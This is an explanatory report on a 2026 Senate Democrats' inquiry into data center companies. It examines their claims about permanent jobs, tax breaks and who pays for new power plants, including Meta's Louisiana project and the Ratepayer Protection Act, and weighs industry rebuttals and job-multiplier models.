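# The 2026 Senate Report Accusing Tech Companies of Misleading the Public About Data Center Jobs

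## What data centers are and how the Senate inquiry began

In October 2026 US Senators Elizabeth Warren (Massachusetts), Richard Blumenthal (Connecticut) and Chris Van Hollen (Maryland), all Democrats, published a report on seven companies that build or run data centers. According to Popli's *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers* (2026), the senators argued that large tech firms mislead the public about the costs and benefits of these projects. Much of the dispute is about jobs. A community that takes a data center commits land and electricity to it and often gives up tax revenue, and jobs are a large part of what companies offer in return.

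### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building or campus of computers that store, process and send data. It holds racks of servers, storage drives and network equipment, along with the cooling machinery and backup generators that keep them running. In a letter to the senators, Google (2026) listed Search, Gmail, Maps and its Gemini AI models among the services that run in its centers. Most AI computing happens on chips called GPUs. It includes training, which builds a model by running very large amounts of data through it, and inference, which uses the finished model to answer people's requests. Training suits very large sites. Inference tends to need less power and benefits from being close to users, as the data center company Equinix explained in its own letter.

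The industry measures data centers in megawatts (MW) because the electricity supply limits how much computing a site can do. A megawatt is a rate of electricity use. A data center with 100 MW of capacity can draw up to 100 MW at any moment, though its actual use varies. At full capacity, it would use 100 megawatt-hours of energy in an hour. Capacity has been rising for reasons that have little to do with building size. The power each GPU needs has risen about 3.5 times in five years, according to Microsoft.

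Companies count megawatts differently. Digital Realty, which rents out data center space, reports "IT capacity", meaning the power available to the computers alone, but the utility must also power the cooling and lighting. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. Equinix put its own average at 1.39 and the industry's at 1.56, while Google reported 1.09 for its large sites. Computers drawing 100 MW would therefore need about 109 MW from the grid at a typical large Google site and about 156 MW at an average industry site. A jobs-per-megawatt figure should specify which measure it uses, because dividing the same number of staff by total power gives a smaller ratio.

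Press accounts of the senators' report compare the power use of a 100 MW data center with that of 100,000 homes. The comparison appears in Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers* and in InternetUA's *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the TIME story. The figure is somewhat too high. An American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so a 100 MW data center uses as much power as roughly 83,000 homes at full load and about 67,000 at 80 percent load. The 100,000 figure assumes that a home averages one kilowatt, which looks like a convenient rounding.

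Blumenthal (2026) came closer in a March letter to state utility regulators, equating 5 gigawatts (5,000 MW) with nearly four million homes, or about 80,000 for every 100 MW. The gigawatt figure refers to peak load, according to a footnote in the letter. The error in the press version is modest and does not affect the job numbers. Warren's office made a looser claim when the inquiry opened, writing that a single data center uses enough electricity for "hundreds of thousands of homes". Two hundred thousand homes need about 240 MW. The largest sites use that much, but most of the sites the seven companies run use far less.

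### The seven companies

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft run hyperscale data centers, very large sites that each serve one big cloud or AI company. *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a Local Progress guide for local officials who want to stop or slow such projects, describes these sites as typically holding thousands of servers, often on more than a million square feet. Meta counted 26 US data centers in operation or under construction in January 2026. The biggest new projects are much larger. Meta's Hyperion development would draw up to 5 gigawatts, according to Blumenthal's letter.

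Equinix and Digital Realty mainly run colocation data centers, where other companies rent space and power for their own machines. Equinix's colocation sites in the United States average about 10 MW, and none exceeds 35 MW, though a single site may house hundreds of customers. Hyperion at full size would draw as much power as 500 average Equinix colocation sites. Digital Realty reported nearly three gigawatts across more than 300 data centers worldwide, or around 10 MW each. Equinix also has a hyperscale business, in which one customer or a handful may lease tens or even hundreds of megawatts. It had one such US campus under construction and another in planning.

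CoreWeave, the seventh company, sells cloud computing built for AI. It told the senators that it operates 41 data centers, not all of which it owns, with about 590 MW of active power, or roughly 14 MW each on average. It also objected to being grouped with much larger companies, saying it is "not a hyperscale technology conglomerate". The objection has some merit. A claim about what "a data center" brings to a town can refer to a 10 MW building in a city or to a campus that needs its own power plants.

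### From electricity bills to jobs and taxes

The inquiry began with letters about electricity bills, which the senators sent to the seven companies on December 15, 2025, and announced the next day in *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Open Investigation into Big Tech Data Centers’ Role* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). They argued that when data centers raise demand, a utility builds power plants and transmission lines and recovers the cost through the rates all its customers pay, so households end up paying for equipment they did not need. The senators pointed to Indiana Michigan Power, which expected to spend $17 billion on new plants to meet data center demand in its region. According to Belanger's *Senators count the shady ways data centers pass energy costs on* (2025), they also cited an estimate that prices in some areas had risen by as much as 267 percent in five years.

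The senators complained from the start that tech companies "regularly hide as much information as possible" from the communities where they build, but the December announcement does not mention jobs or tax breaks.

The senators set a deadline of January 12, 2026. Five companies dated their replies that day, Meta followed on January 14 and Amazon on January 16. Several of them disputed the premise. Amazon, Google, Meta and Equinix all cited a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, which found that growing demand had tended to hold electricity prices down in recent years. A grid has large fixed costs, and when it sells more electricity, each customer pays a smaller share of them. But extra demand can also raise prices if it requires new equipment, so the net effect depends on how much equipment is needed and who has agreed to pay for it. The study's price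 data cover 2019 to 2024, which makes them a limited guide to later years. The Department of Energy projects that data centers could reach 12 percent of national power consumption by 2028.

Warren's office released the replies on January 22 in *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (2026), which presented them as a partial victory. Google wrote that it would pay for all the electricity it uses and contribute to other costs of growth. Microsoft, CoreWeave and Equinix supported separate rate classes, which are price categories for very large customers, designed to keep the cost of serving them off household bills. The senators called this a reversal of the industry's position. Their evidence was a December 2024 statement in which Google described such a class as "discriminatory". But Google was not among the three companies they named as now in favor, so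 the reversal is less clear than they suggested.

The senators also warned, correctly, that a rate class alone would not protect households if a company abandoned its data center and left a utility with plants that nobody needed. Some of the companies' replies had already addressed this risk. Equinix described "take-or-pay" contracts, under which it pays the utility even if a project never materializes, and Amazon listed minimum charges, financial guarantees and commitments of ten years or more. The senators' complaint that no company disclosed the rates it pays for power was harder to answer. Google said that it keeps prices confidential to protect competition and that regulators can review them. CoreWeave cited ordinary commercial confidentiality, and Equinix offered the senators' staff a private briefing.

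In their letters, the companies mentioned jobs mostly as a selling point. Amazon wrote of "thousands of high-skilled jobs". Meta reported 3,800 construction jobs at the three sites it had begun in 2025, but only "thousands" of permanent jobs across all its operating centers. Microsoft put construction jobs in the thousands and permanent jobs for technicians, engineers and other professionals in the hundreds. None of the seven letters contains a permanent headcount for any named site. Google, CoreWeave and Digital Realty also mentioned tax incentives in general terms, without amounts.

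By October these side issues had become central. The TIME story appeared on October 8, and Warren's announcement followed on October 9. Its headline, as carried by Targeted News Service, said the companies were continuing to seek tax breaks and use nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which bar officials and others from revealing details of a project. By then, staff had asked the companies for more information and interviewed employees, according to InternetUA. Two of the senators had also opened separate inquiries. Blumenthal asked state regulators about NDAs in March. Axios' *Sen. Warren wants info on private equity deals for data centers* (2026) reports that Warren wrote to four large investors in June about possible overlaps in the ownership of data centers and utilities, which she did not allege to be improper.

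The TIME story appeared 297 days, just under ten months, after the date of the letters. Tom's Hardware called the investigation "year-long", which could be right only if staff had started work well before they wrote to anyone.

### The legal standing of the inquiry

The report is the work of three senators' offices and is not a finding of the Senate. Tom's Hardware overstated the Senate's role by attributing the investigation to "the U.S. Senate", as did Warren's office in January by calling it "this Senate investigation".

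Part of the difference is that committees and subcommittees, which run the Senate's formal investigations, can issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents). Members of the majority party chair them. Democrats were in the minority throughout the inquiry, and Warren was the Banking Committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. A senator without a committee's backing can write a letter and publish any reply, but cannot compel one.

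Everything in the record indicates that the inquiry into the seven companies was of the second kind, with no committee adopting it and the companies answering voluntarily. Neither the December announcement nor the January one names a committee, a Senate rule or a subpoena. The companies addressed their replies to the three senators personally and left out information they preferred not to give. By contrast, Blumenthal wrote to state regulators on behalf of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. He cited the Senate rule and resolution behind its authority, signed as its ranking member and copied its Republican chairman, Ron Johnson. Even in those letters, he requested documents and did not order anyone to produce them.

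The companies were under no legal pressure to answer, which affects how much their answers can prove. A company's refusal to give a number shows that it would rather not publish the number, but does not show that the number is bad. An answer that hurts the company is better evidence, since the company gave it voluntarily. It also matters that the senators were not neutral. By the end of February, two of the three had introduced bills on who should pay for data centers' electricity. Van Hollen introduced his own, and Blumenthal introduced one with Josh Hawley, a Republican.

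### The moratorium movement

The inquiry coincided with a wave of local opposition to data centers. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $98 billion in projects blocked or delayed around the second quarter of 2025, a figure repeated in NCRC's *The Local Costs of the AI Boom*. That total includes projects that were only delayed, so it overstates the value of those blocked. Some places later passed moratoriums (temporary halts on new construction) or outright bans. Our Revolution (2026), a group campaigning for a national moratorium, reports that 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban in 2026 and calls it the country's first.

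State legislators considered pausing new data centers early in 2026. A New York bill would have paused them for three years, according to a news story reposted by techyes. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had called for a national moratorium in December 2025, the same month as the letters to the seven companies. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a moratorium bill in late March 2026.

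NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) describes a dispute that cuts across both parties and has produced unexpected alliances. Warren worked with Hawley to press the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, for a mandatory survey of data centers' energy use. The agency replied in April that it planned one. Until then, it had run only voluntary pilot studies in a few regions.

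In September 2026, the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have required states to consider making large electricity users cover the extra costs they cause. The bill then failed a procedural vote in the Senate, 43 to 57. Democrats blocked it because they thought it was too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The three senators published their report within weeks of that vote.

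## What the senators' October 2026 report says

The report covers jobs, tax breaks, electricity costs and secrecy. Its findings circulated mainly through press accounts, which differ in how strongly they state the central charge. In TIME, Popli wrote that the senators accuse major tech firms of "misleading the public about the costs and benefits" of their projects. Tom's Hardware limited the charge to "some developers", and InternetUA wrote only that the companies may be misleading people. These are reporters' paraphrases, so small differences in wording should not carry much weight.

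Warren's office worded its own announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, differently. According to the headline, the companies had revealed that they "Are Not Paying Their Full Costs". The announcement opens with the report's claim that the "data center industry is bulldozing local communities". These complaints are more about bad deals than dishonesty. Evidence of a bad deal is not necessarily evidence of deception, because a company could accurately describe a terrible deal it made with a town.

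### The argument about jobs and tax breaks

The senators first argue that developers stress construction jobs when they seek incentives, according to InternetUA's account of the report. Building has not started at that stage, and the construction workforce is usually the largest number of jobs a developer can honestly promise. Those jobs end when the site opens, while the demand for power continues and the tax break may too.

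Entergy, the utility that will supply Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, followed this pattern in its announcement. It promised "thousands of construction jobs from 2026 to 2031" but gave no number for the "permanent roles" it mentioned. Entergy is not one of the seven companies, but Meta's January letter had the same imbalance.

Several of the companies declined to give the senators full figures for permanent staff, InternetUA reports. Some of those that answered put the permanent workforce at about one person for each megawatt of power a site needs, so a 100 MW data center would employ about 100 people after construction. This is probably the senators' best evidence on jobs, because it came from companies with an incentive to give a high number. The figure is still rough. InternetUA relates it to a site's electricity demand and Tom's Hardware to its capacity, and neither measure is precise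 without stating whether cooling is included.

Even if the ratio is only roughly right, it implies a huge investment for each permanent job. InternetUA puts Meta's Louisiana project at $50 billion and 4,500 MW. At one worker per megawatt, the project would create 4,500 permanent jobs, or one for about every $11 million invested. That would impress an official who judges projects by the money invested, but perhaps not one who wants jobs in return for a subsidy.

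The senators suggest that the most valuable tax break for data centers may be the exemption from sales tax on computer equipment, although public arguments about incentives often concern property tax. They estimate that GPUs account for about 39 percent of the cost of an average 1 GW AI data center. For every $10 billion spent on such a site, $3.9 billion would go to GPUs, and a 6 percent sales tax on them would come to $234 million. The exemption could be worth more, since states may also exempt other server parts.

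The jobs figure matters more because the value of the tax exemption rises with spending on chips, which has little to do with how many people work at the site. A company that replaces its GPUs with more expensive ones gets a bigger tax break without hiring anyone.

Some of the companies have since offered tax concessions. ABC News' *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026) describes promises to take fewer public subsidies, made as host communities turned against the projects. Google says it will pay full property taxes on buildings and land at all new campuses, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Pledges Leave Grid-Cost Dispute Unresolved* (2026). That pledge does not cover the tax exemption on equipment, which the senators consider the most valuable.

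### False statements, selective emphasis and withheld figures

The word "misleading" can cover several kinds of conduct, and the evidence is weakest for false statements about jobs. To show that a company made one, the senators would need a specific claim and a fact that contradicts it, such as a promise of 300 permanent jobs at a site that ended up with 80. InternetUA's account of the findings contains no such case. Announcements that thousands of people will build a data center are often true, and Amazon's January reference to "thousands of high-skilled jobs" is too vague to test.

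A charge of selective emphasis has more support. A true statement can mislead if the speaker knows that listeners will draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a resident who hears about 1,500 jobs may well assume that most of them will last. But emphasis is a matter of degree, and construction workers do get real wages. A pattern across seven companies makes the charge plausible in general, but proving it in a particular town would require knowing what the developer advertised, what it told officials in private, and whether the officials asked about permanent jobs before they voted.

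The evidence is strongest on withheld figures, because the senators themselves asked for permanent headcounts and several companies did not provide them in full. Some doubt remains, because InternetUA describes the missing information as comprehensive data on permanent staff, so a company that reported its own employees but not its contractors might count as having refused. The companies also had no legal duty to answer. Still, a company that operates a data center knows roughly how many people work there, and confidentiality is a weaker reason for withholding headcounts than electricity prices, since it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from learning that the number is 60 or 120.

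Withholding the number of permanent jobs also makes the emphasis on construction jobs more misleading. If a developer gave both numbers, residents could weigh them, and it would hardly matter which came first.

### Who pays for new power plants and lines

The report's main finding on electricity is that none of the seven companies accepted the senators' proposed principle that a data center company should pay for all new energy infrastructure the grid would not need without its data centers. According to InternetUA, the companies said they would cover the direct costs of serving their sites, but argued that new power plants and transmission lines can also benefit other customers. EconoTimes likewise reports that the companies accept paying for infrastructure dedicated to their sites but oppose covering the full cost of wider grid improvements.

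The dispute between the senators and the companies has narrowed since the start of the year. In January, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that all energy users pay for the upgrades that connect data centers to the grid. By October, the senators acknowledged that the companies had accepted at least the costs of equipment that serves them alone. They still disagree about the costs of shared equipment, such as a power plant that feeds the whole grid, or a line that the utility built because a data center was coming but that relieves congestion for everyone.

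Google's January letter blurs the two positions. Google first wrote that planning helps ensure that it, and not local residents, "pays for any new grid infrastructure required for our growth". Taken literally, that is very close to the senators' principle. On the next page, Google promised to cover infrastructure "directly attributable" to its growth, then described its fair share as what utilities build "specifically to serve our operations". The first statement would cover a transmission line that Google's demand makes necessary but other customers also use, while the last would not. If Google rejected the senators' principle by October, as InternetUA reports, its first statement offered more than it was willing to pay. This comes closer to a false statement than anything in the jobs dispute, though "helps ensure" is weaker than a guarantee.

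The companies' argument about shared benefits is a serious one. Suppose a data center causes a utility to build a $100 million line in five years instead of ten. At a 6 percent cost of capital, building it five years early costs about $25 million, measured at the time of construction. Charging the data center the full $100 million would give everyone else a free line. Utilities have also traditionally spread the cost of shared plants over all their customers, including those whose growth made the plants necessary, and the companies can fairly ask why a data center should face a stricter rule than a steel mill.

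The senators have a reasonable answer based on risk. Households did not ask for the line, and forecasts of future need can be wrong. If the demand never arrives, other customers pay part of the bill for equipment they do not use. This risk is greater with AI projects than it was with a steel mill because AI projects are larger. A utility that builds several gigawatts for one customer is taking a very large risk on that customer, and it seems fair for the customer to bear most of it.

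In its letter, Google describes several arrangements that together address a good part of the risk that worries the senators, though none amounts to paying for every shared upgrade. Under its Capacity Commitment Framework, large customers sign binding contracts before a utility builds, which protects other customers if a large one leaves. Several utilities had adopted the framework by November 2025. Its Clean Transition Tariff, which regulators first approved in Nevada, makes participating customers pay for the new clean power sources they choose as well as for standard service. Google also shifts computing to other times or places when the grid is under strain. That can reduce the need for new plants, because utilities build for the hours of highest demand.

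### Meta's data center and the Texas gas plant

The report's main example comes from Louisiana, where Entergy wants to buy an existing gas plant. InternetUA reports that analysts attribute the purchase mainly to Meta's data center and estimate that the purchase could add $8 to $13 to an average customer's monthly bill. Meta denies that its project is responsible for the cost. The data center would draw about four times as much power as New Orleans does at its peak.

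KPEL, a radio station in Lafayette, reports that the power plant is in Texas, and Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026) identifies it as the 21-year-old Cottonwood Generation Facility. InternetUA places the plant in Richland Parish, Louisiana, but that is where the data center is. KPEL also reports that the average residential customer of Entergy Louisiana would pay roughly $8 more a month, or $96 a year, while a customer using more power in summer could pay closer to $13 more a month.

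Phillip May, who runs Entergy Louisiana, said that "no single customer is driving" the purchase and that the need for more power was well established before Meta showed interest in the state. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the state's Public Service Commission, examined the purchase and found that it might cost customers money in the short term, according to Axios. May could be right about the earlier need and the analysts could still be right about Meta, because a 4,500 MW customer makes an existing power shortage much larger. Meta caused none of the increase if Entergy would have bought the plant anyway, but it caused part of the increase if Entergy would otherwise have bought a smaller plant or bought later.

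The best evidence would be Entergy's forecasts with and without Meta, from before and after Meta chose Louisiana. May's statement alone does not settle the matter, because Entergy wants regulators to approve the purchase. Meta's denial does not settle it either. Still, it seems likely that the state's largest new customer had some effect on how urgently Entergy wanted another power plant.

In March 2026 Meta agreed to finance seven new gas plants in Louisiana, in addition to three that the state had approved the year before, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ten plants would have 7.5 GW of capacity and enlarge the state's grid by more than 30 percent. Davante Lewis, one of the commissioners who regulate Entergy, told Axios that Meta is committed to payments for all ten for 15 to 20 years, to keep the cost off other customers' bills. That arrangement does not cover Cottonwood, a separate purchase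 that serves all of Entergy's customers. Meta can therefore say truthfully that it is paying for the plants built to serve it, even though Entergy's other customers are worried about Cottonwood.

Entergy argues that its customers will gain overall, and says the March agreement will save them an additional $2 billion. Meta also committed $140 million to energy efficiency for vulnerable customers and $120 million, including matching funds, to a program that helps people with their bills. Entergy Louisiana has about 1.1 million customers. If the $2 billion arrived evenly over the 15 to 20 years of Meta's payments, it would average roughly $90 to $120 per customer per year, about the size of the Cottonwood increase. But large industrial customers use much of Louisiana's electricity and would probably get much of the saving, so the agreement would probably offset only part of the increase for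 a typical household.

The ten dedicated plants also carry risks. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in November that one of them was already over its original budget. At that time, regulators had not yet approved the seven newer ones. Who pays for an overrun depends on whether Meta's payments are based on the actual cost or the budgeted one. Gas plants also commonly run for 30 years or more, so these could outlast Meta's contract by a decade or longer. If Meta left when the contract ended, other customers would be left with plants that could be useful or a burden. *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026), from IEEFA, an institute generally critical of fossil fuels, adds that the plants would make the regional grid more dependent on natural gas. That exposes every customer to changes in gas prices, whoever paid for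 the plants.

The $8 increase may never happen. *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that in July an analyst called the $1.8 billion Cottonwood deal "increasingly in doubt" and that Entergy was looking for ways to reduce its cost to customers. Entergy's chief executive, Drew Marsh, conceded that Cottonwood "isn't the shiniest new plant out there". The senators' example shows how a data center might raise bills, but it was a forecast based on a purchase that regulators had not approved.

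### Whether data centers have raised electricity prices

The evidence on past prices mostly points the other way. In its letter, Google cited the Lawrence Berkeley research, noting that prices had fallen since 2019 in states where demand grew faster, such as North Dakota and Virginia. Within hours of the senators' first announcement in December 2025, Amazon published a study it had commissioned from the research firm E3, Bisnow reports. E3 concluded that Amazon's data centers do not contribute meaningfully to rising power costs. The study deserves some suspicion because Amazon paid for it and released it during a political fight, but its conclusion does not conflict with the independent research.

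The comparison between states can't establish cause. Data center companies look for places with cheap and plentiful electricity, so low prices may attract data centers rather than result from them. However, a June 2026 causal study of electricity prices found that data centers had lowered residential prices. This is evidence against the senators' claim, made when they opened the inquiry, that data centers generally raise household bills.

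It weakens the October finding less, because that finding concerns what the companies are willing to pay for. Prices can fall even if a company rejects the senators' principle. For example, a utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year that sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year would charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, ignoring fuel. If a data center then buys another 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year and requires new equipment costing $300 million a year, total costs rise to $1.3 billion, spread over 15 billion kilowatt-hours, and the price falls to about 8.7 cents. The data center pays about $433 million a year, which is more than the cost it added.

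If the new equipment costs $700 million a year instead, the price rises to about 11.3 cents. The data center pays $567 million, and the other customers cover the remaining $133 million. They break even if the equipment costs $500 million a year, because each kilowatt-hour the data center buys then adds as much cost as the old average. Whether households gain depends on how much the new equipment costs, and they are much better off on a grid with spare capacity than on one that has to build more.

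The result also depends on what the data center pays. Large customers usually get lower rates than households because they are cheaper to serve. If the data center in the first case paid only 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would contribute $250 million toward $300 million of new costs, and everyone else's bills would go up. The senators were right to press for the actual rates, which the companies would not disclose, because outsiders need them to check whether a particular data center covers its costs.

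The claim in Warren's headline that companies are "Not Paying Their Full Costs" goes too far. A company that refuses to promise to pay for every upgrade it causes may still be paying more than its costs through ordinary rates. But the past is an unreliable guide to projects like Hyperion, because estimates based on past prices mostly reflect smaller data centers and grids with more spare capacity. A utility that has to build ten power plants for one customer is much more likely to pass the break-even point, unless that customer's contract covers the difference. The price studies are good evidence of how data centers have affected bills so far, and the senators' principle is best understood as protection against what future data centers might do to them.

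### The Ratepayer Protection Act and the senators' remedies

InternetUA and EconoTimes do not report any recommendations from the October report, but the senators had already made it fairly clear that they want companies to pay for all the infrastructure their data centers require. Van Hollen said in January that his bill would require data centers to cover the cost of the energy they need. Warren called for more openness about how data centers operate and an end to the NDAs that local communities sign. The senators also jointly pressed the companies for the electricity rates in their contracts.

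Congress had just considered a weaker measure, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would only have required states to consider making large users pay the extra costs they cause. A state could have held hearings, rejected the idea and still complied with the law, which may help explain why almost nobody in the House voted against the bill.

Republicans first tried to pass the bill in the Senate on September 17. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, blocked it as too weak and proposed an alternative (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, 2026). One senator can block a bill when its supporters ask for unanimous consent. *Senate Democrat blocks data center electricity costs bill* (Weaver, 2026) described the effort as bipartisan, which fits the House vote better than the Senate dispute.

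The bill failed again on September 30, in a recorded procedural vote of 57 to 43. InternetUA reports that 57 senators opposed it and 43 supported it, but this almost certainly reverses the sides. CBS News reports that Democrats blocked a Republican-led bill. Republicans held the majority, so if only 43 senators had supported it, a good number of Republicans would have voted against their own party's bill. More likely, 57 senators voted to proceed, three short of the 60 normally needed to end debate. Forty-one opponents are enough to stop a bill at this stage. No Dirty Data Center Deal was using its campaign page, *BAAJA Vote Tracker*, to try to assemble that number against another bill in November.

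The vote complicates the senators' case a little. Their report came out nine days later and criticized the companies for refusing to pay the full cost of grid upgrades, even though Democrats had just blocked a bill that would have moved toward making them pay. Democrats had a coherent reason to object, since a weak federal law can reduce the pressure on Congress to pass a stronger one. But blocking the bill left no federal rule for now, so the question stayed with state legislatures and with regulators like those in Louisiana. Legislatures in 30 states considered data center siting, electricity, water or the sharing of infrastructure costs during their 2026 sessions, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by EconoTimes.

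## The case for data centers, and the case for stricter deals

The seven companies do not appear to have answered the October report at any length in public. Their arguments about jobs come mainly from their January letters and from two lobby groups, the Data Center Coalition and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. They argue that a data center should not be judged by how many people work inside it, because most of the benefit goes to builders, suppliers and local governments. Some policy researchers agree with the senators that the usual deal is poor, but they want communities to bargain harder and ask for more than jobs.

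### Why the industry looks beyond on-site jobs

The coalition's president, Levi (2025), told a House hearing that its members' investments "support hundreds of thousands of quality jobs across the nation". "Support" covers more people than "employ". Besides a data center company's own technicians, it includes the electricians who wire the building, the factory workers who make its cooling units and, less directly, the staff of the restaurant where the electricians eat.

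The January letters use the same broad count. Amazon expected its planned investments to support thousands of full-time equivalent jobs a year "across the data center supply chain". It said the more than $30 billion it had invested in Oregon since 2012 supported over 7,400 jobs annually. Full-time equivalents are a fair unit because they keep a six-month wiring job from counting as much as a permanent one. But Amazon did not say how many of the 7,400 jobs involve running data centers and how many involve building or supplying them.

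CoreWeave said it had created "hundreds of jobs" in the communities where its data centers operate, many of them open to people early in their careers. At one worker per megawatt, the ratio in the senators' report, its 590 MW would mean about 590 jobs. That is consistent with CoreWeave's claim, although the claim may leave out people who work for the landlords of rented sites. Google and Equinix gave no job counts, but Equinix described paid internships and courses it designs with community colleges. Digital Realty told reporters when the inquiry opened that digital infrastructure "creates high-paying jobs", according to TechSpot.

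The coalition's largest numbers come from a study it commissioned, PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026). According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), PwC credits the industry with supporting 5.5 million jobs in 2024, up from 4.7 million in 2023. Direct employment stayed at just over 1 million, so nearly all of the increase was outside the data centers.

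PwC's figure of a million direct jobs can't describe the kind of workforce the senators asked about. CoreWeave's letter put US data center capacity at around 25,000 MW in 2024, so that would mean 40 jobs per megawatt. PwC must be counting a much wider group, perhaps including people who sell computing services from offices elsewhere. The 5.5 million total is of little use to a town trying to work out how many jobs one data center would bring, though it may be a reasonable estimate of everyone whose work has some connection to data centers.

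The Chamber has been more forthcoming about permanent staff. *Data Center Advocacy* (2026), talking points it wrote for its allies in May, says a hyperscale campus typically sustains 100 to 150 permanent full-time operations jobs. It puts the average technician's salary at $85,000, often twice the median household income nearby. It also cites polling in which 63 percent of people found the jobs argument convincing, yet it advises allies to open with responsible development and tax revenue when they speak to local residents. This doesn't fit the senators' picture of an industry that emphasizes construction jobs and hides how many are permanent. Still, a lobby group's advice is weak evidence of what developers tell officials when they ask for incentives.

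Local tax revenue is the strongest part of the industry's case. Amazon reported $542.9 million in Virginia property taxes for 2024, a figure that may include its warehouses and offices. It also paid $54.2 million across two Oregon counties, and it estimates that its taxes and fees equal a third of the tax base in one, Morrow County. A data center's small workforce also helps local budgets, since 50 employees bring few children into the schools and few cars onto the roads. It is harder to tell whether the revenue exceeds what governments give up in tax breaks, and Amazon does not address this in its letter.

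The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, defends the industry in *Data Centers*. It argues that communities gain most when tax rules treat a data center's equipment and investments as favorably as those of other businesses. On this view, a tax exemption for servers is good tax policy whether or not the company creates jobs.

### The Chamber of Commerce's 50 MW data center

On October 15, 2026, a week after the TIME story about the senators' report, the Chamber published its own estimates in *The Community and Economic Impacts of Data Centers* (2026). The study was probably under way well before then, and the Chamber's press release does not mention the senators, though the timing makes the study look like a reply.

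The study concerns a "mid-sized" data center, which the Chamber defines as 50 MW, a hundredth of the size Meta plans for Hyperion. According to the press release, *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026), construction takes two years, supports more than 5,200 jobs in each year and adds nearly $700 million to the state's GDP. The release is unclear about whether the $700 million covers one year or both. One year is more likely, because two years would mean only about $67,000 of output per worker per year, which is low for construction.

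The Chamber estimates that once the data center opens, it supports about 740 jobs a year for 20 years, along with $175 million in annual economic activity and $125 million in annual personal income. That is 86 percent fewer jobs than during construction. The Chamber's web page calls the remaining jobs "local careers", but according to the press release they are spread across the state, so the host county would get only some of them.

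Construction provides about 10,400 job-years of work (5,200 jobs for two years), and operation provides about 14,800 (740 jobs for 20 years). If the estimates are right, most of the work comes after the data center opens, so the benefits don't end with construction.

But neither the web page nor the press release gives the number of the 740 people who would work at the data center. At the ratio some companies gave the senators, about 50 would work there and the other 690 elsewhere. Those 50 jobs would provide 1,000 job-years over two decades, or 4 percent of the total for both phases. Even if the site had 150 staff, the maximum in the Chamber's talking points for a typical hyperscale campus, about four out of five of the jobs would be elsewhere.

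The Chamber's estimates for individual states also suggest that most of the jobs are off site:

| State | Jobs during construction | State GDP during construction | Jobs during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 4,392 | $493 million | 635 |
| Alabama | 5,052 | $581 million | 739 |
| California | 6,445 | $1,205 million | 1,066 |
| Arizona | 6,932 | $937 million | 1,122 |

A 50 MW data center presumably needs about as many staff in Arizona as in Arkansas, so the extra 487 operating jobs in Arizona must come mostly from how the Chamber's model represents the two states' economies.

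The Chamber also says the industry's wages average $119,000 above the national average. The national average is roughly $70,000, so the industry's would be about $190,000, more than twice the technician's wage in the Chamber's own talking points. The higher figure probably includes software engineers and managers, many of whom work far from any data center.

The study also estimates five-year local tax revenue of $174 million in Dallas County, Texas; $114 million in Prince William County, Virginia; $111 million in Fulton County, Georgia; and $96 million in Franklin County, Ohio. The Dallas figure is about $35 million a year, or $700,000 per employee if the site has 50. These estimates are more useful to a county than the job totals because they are at least specific to the county.

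In 2017 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimated that the average data center contributed $32.5 million a year to its community, less than a fifth of its new estimate. Data centers have since become larger and their equipment more expensive, but the two studies' methods may also differ, so the comparison is rough.

### How input-output models turn spending into jobs

The Chamber used REMI PI+, software that forecasts a state's economy with and without a project and reports the difference. Its core is an input-output model. IMPLAN, another widely used program, uses the same kind of model.

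An input-output model starts with a table showing what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its own sales. Suppose a data center spends $1 million on cooling equipment from a local manufacturer. The model uses the table to estimate how much metal, trucking and accounting the manufacturer buys, then what those suppliers buy, and so on in ever smaller rounds. Total sales after all the rounds are *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*, where *f* is the new spending, *A* is the table of purchases and *I* is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number one). The model then converts sales into jobs, using the average number of workers each industry needs per million dollars of sales.

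Analysts sort the jobs into three groups. Direct jobs are at the project itself, indirect jobs are at its suppliers and their suppliers, and induced jobs come from workers spending their wages. The contractors' association AGC gives housing, food and services as examples of this spending. The multiplier is total jobs divided by direct jobs. If a data center has 100 direct jobs and the multiplier is 3, the total is 300, of which 200 are indirect or induced.

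A multiplier of 3 implies that each round of spending supports two-thirds as many local jobs as the one before: 100, then 67, then 44, then 30, and so on, for a total of 300. If the share were one-third, the total would be only 150. The total therefore depends heavily on how much money stays in the area, which is hard to estimate for a data center because so much of its budget goes to chips and servers that few places in the United States make. The models account for purchases from outside the area, but they often rely on average trade patterns, and the analyst has to decide which of a project's purchases to treat as local.

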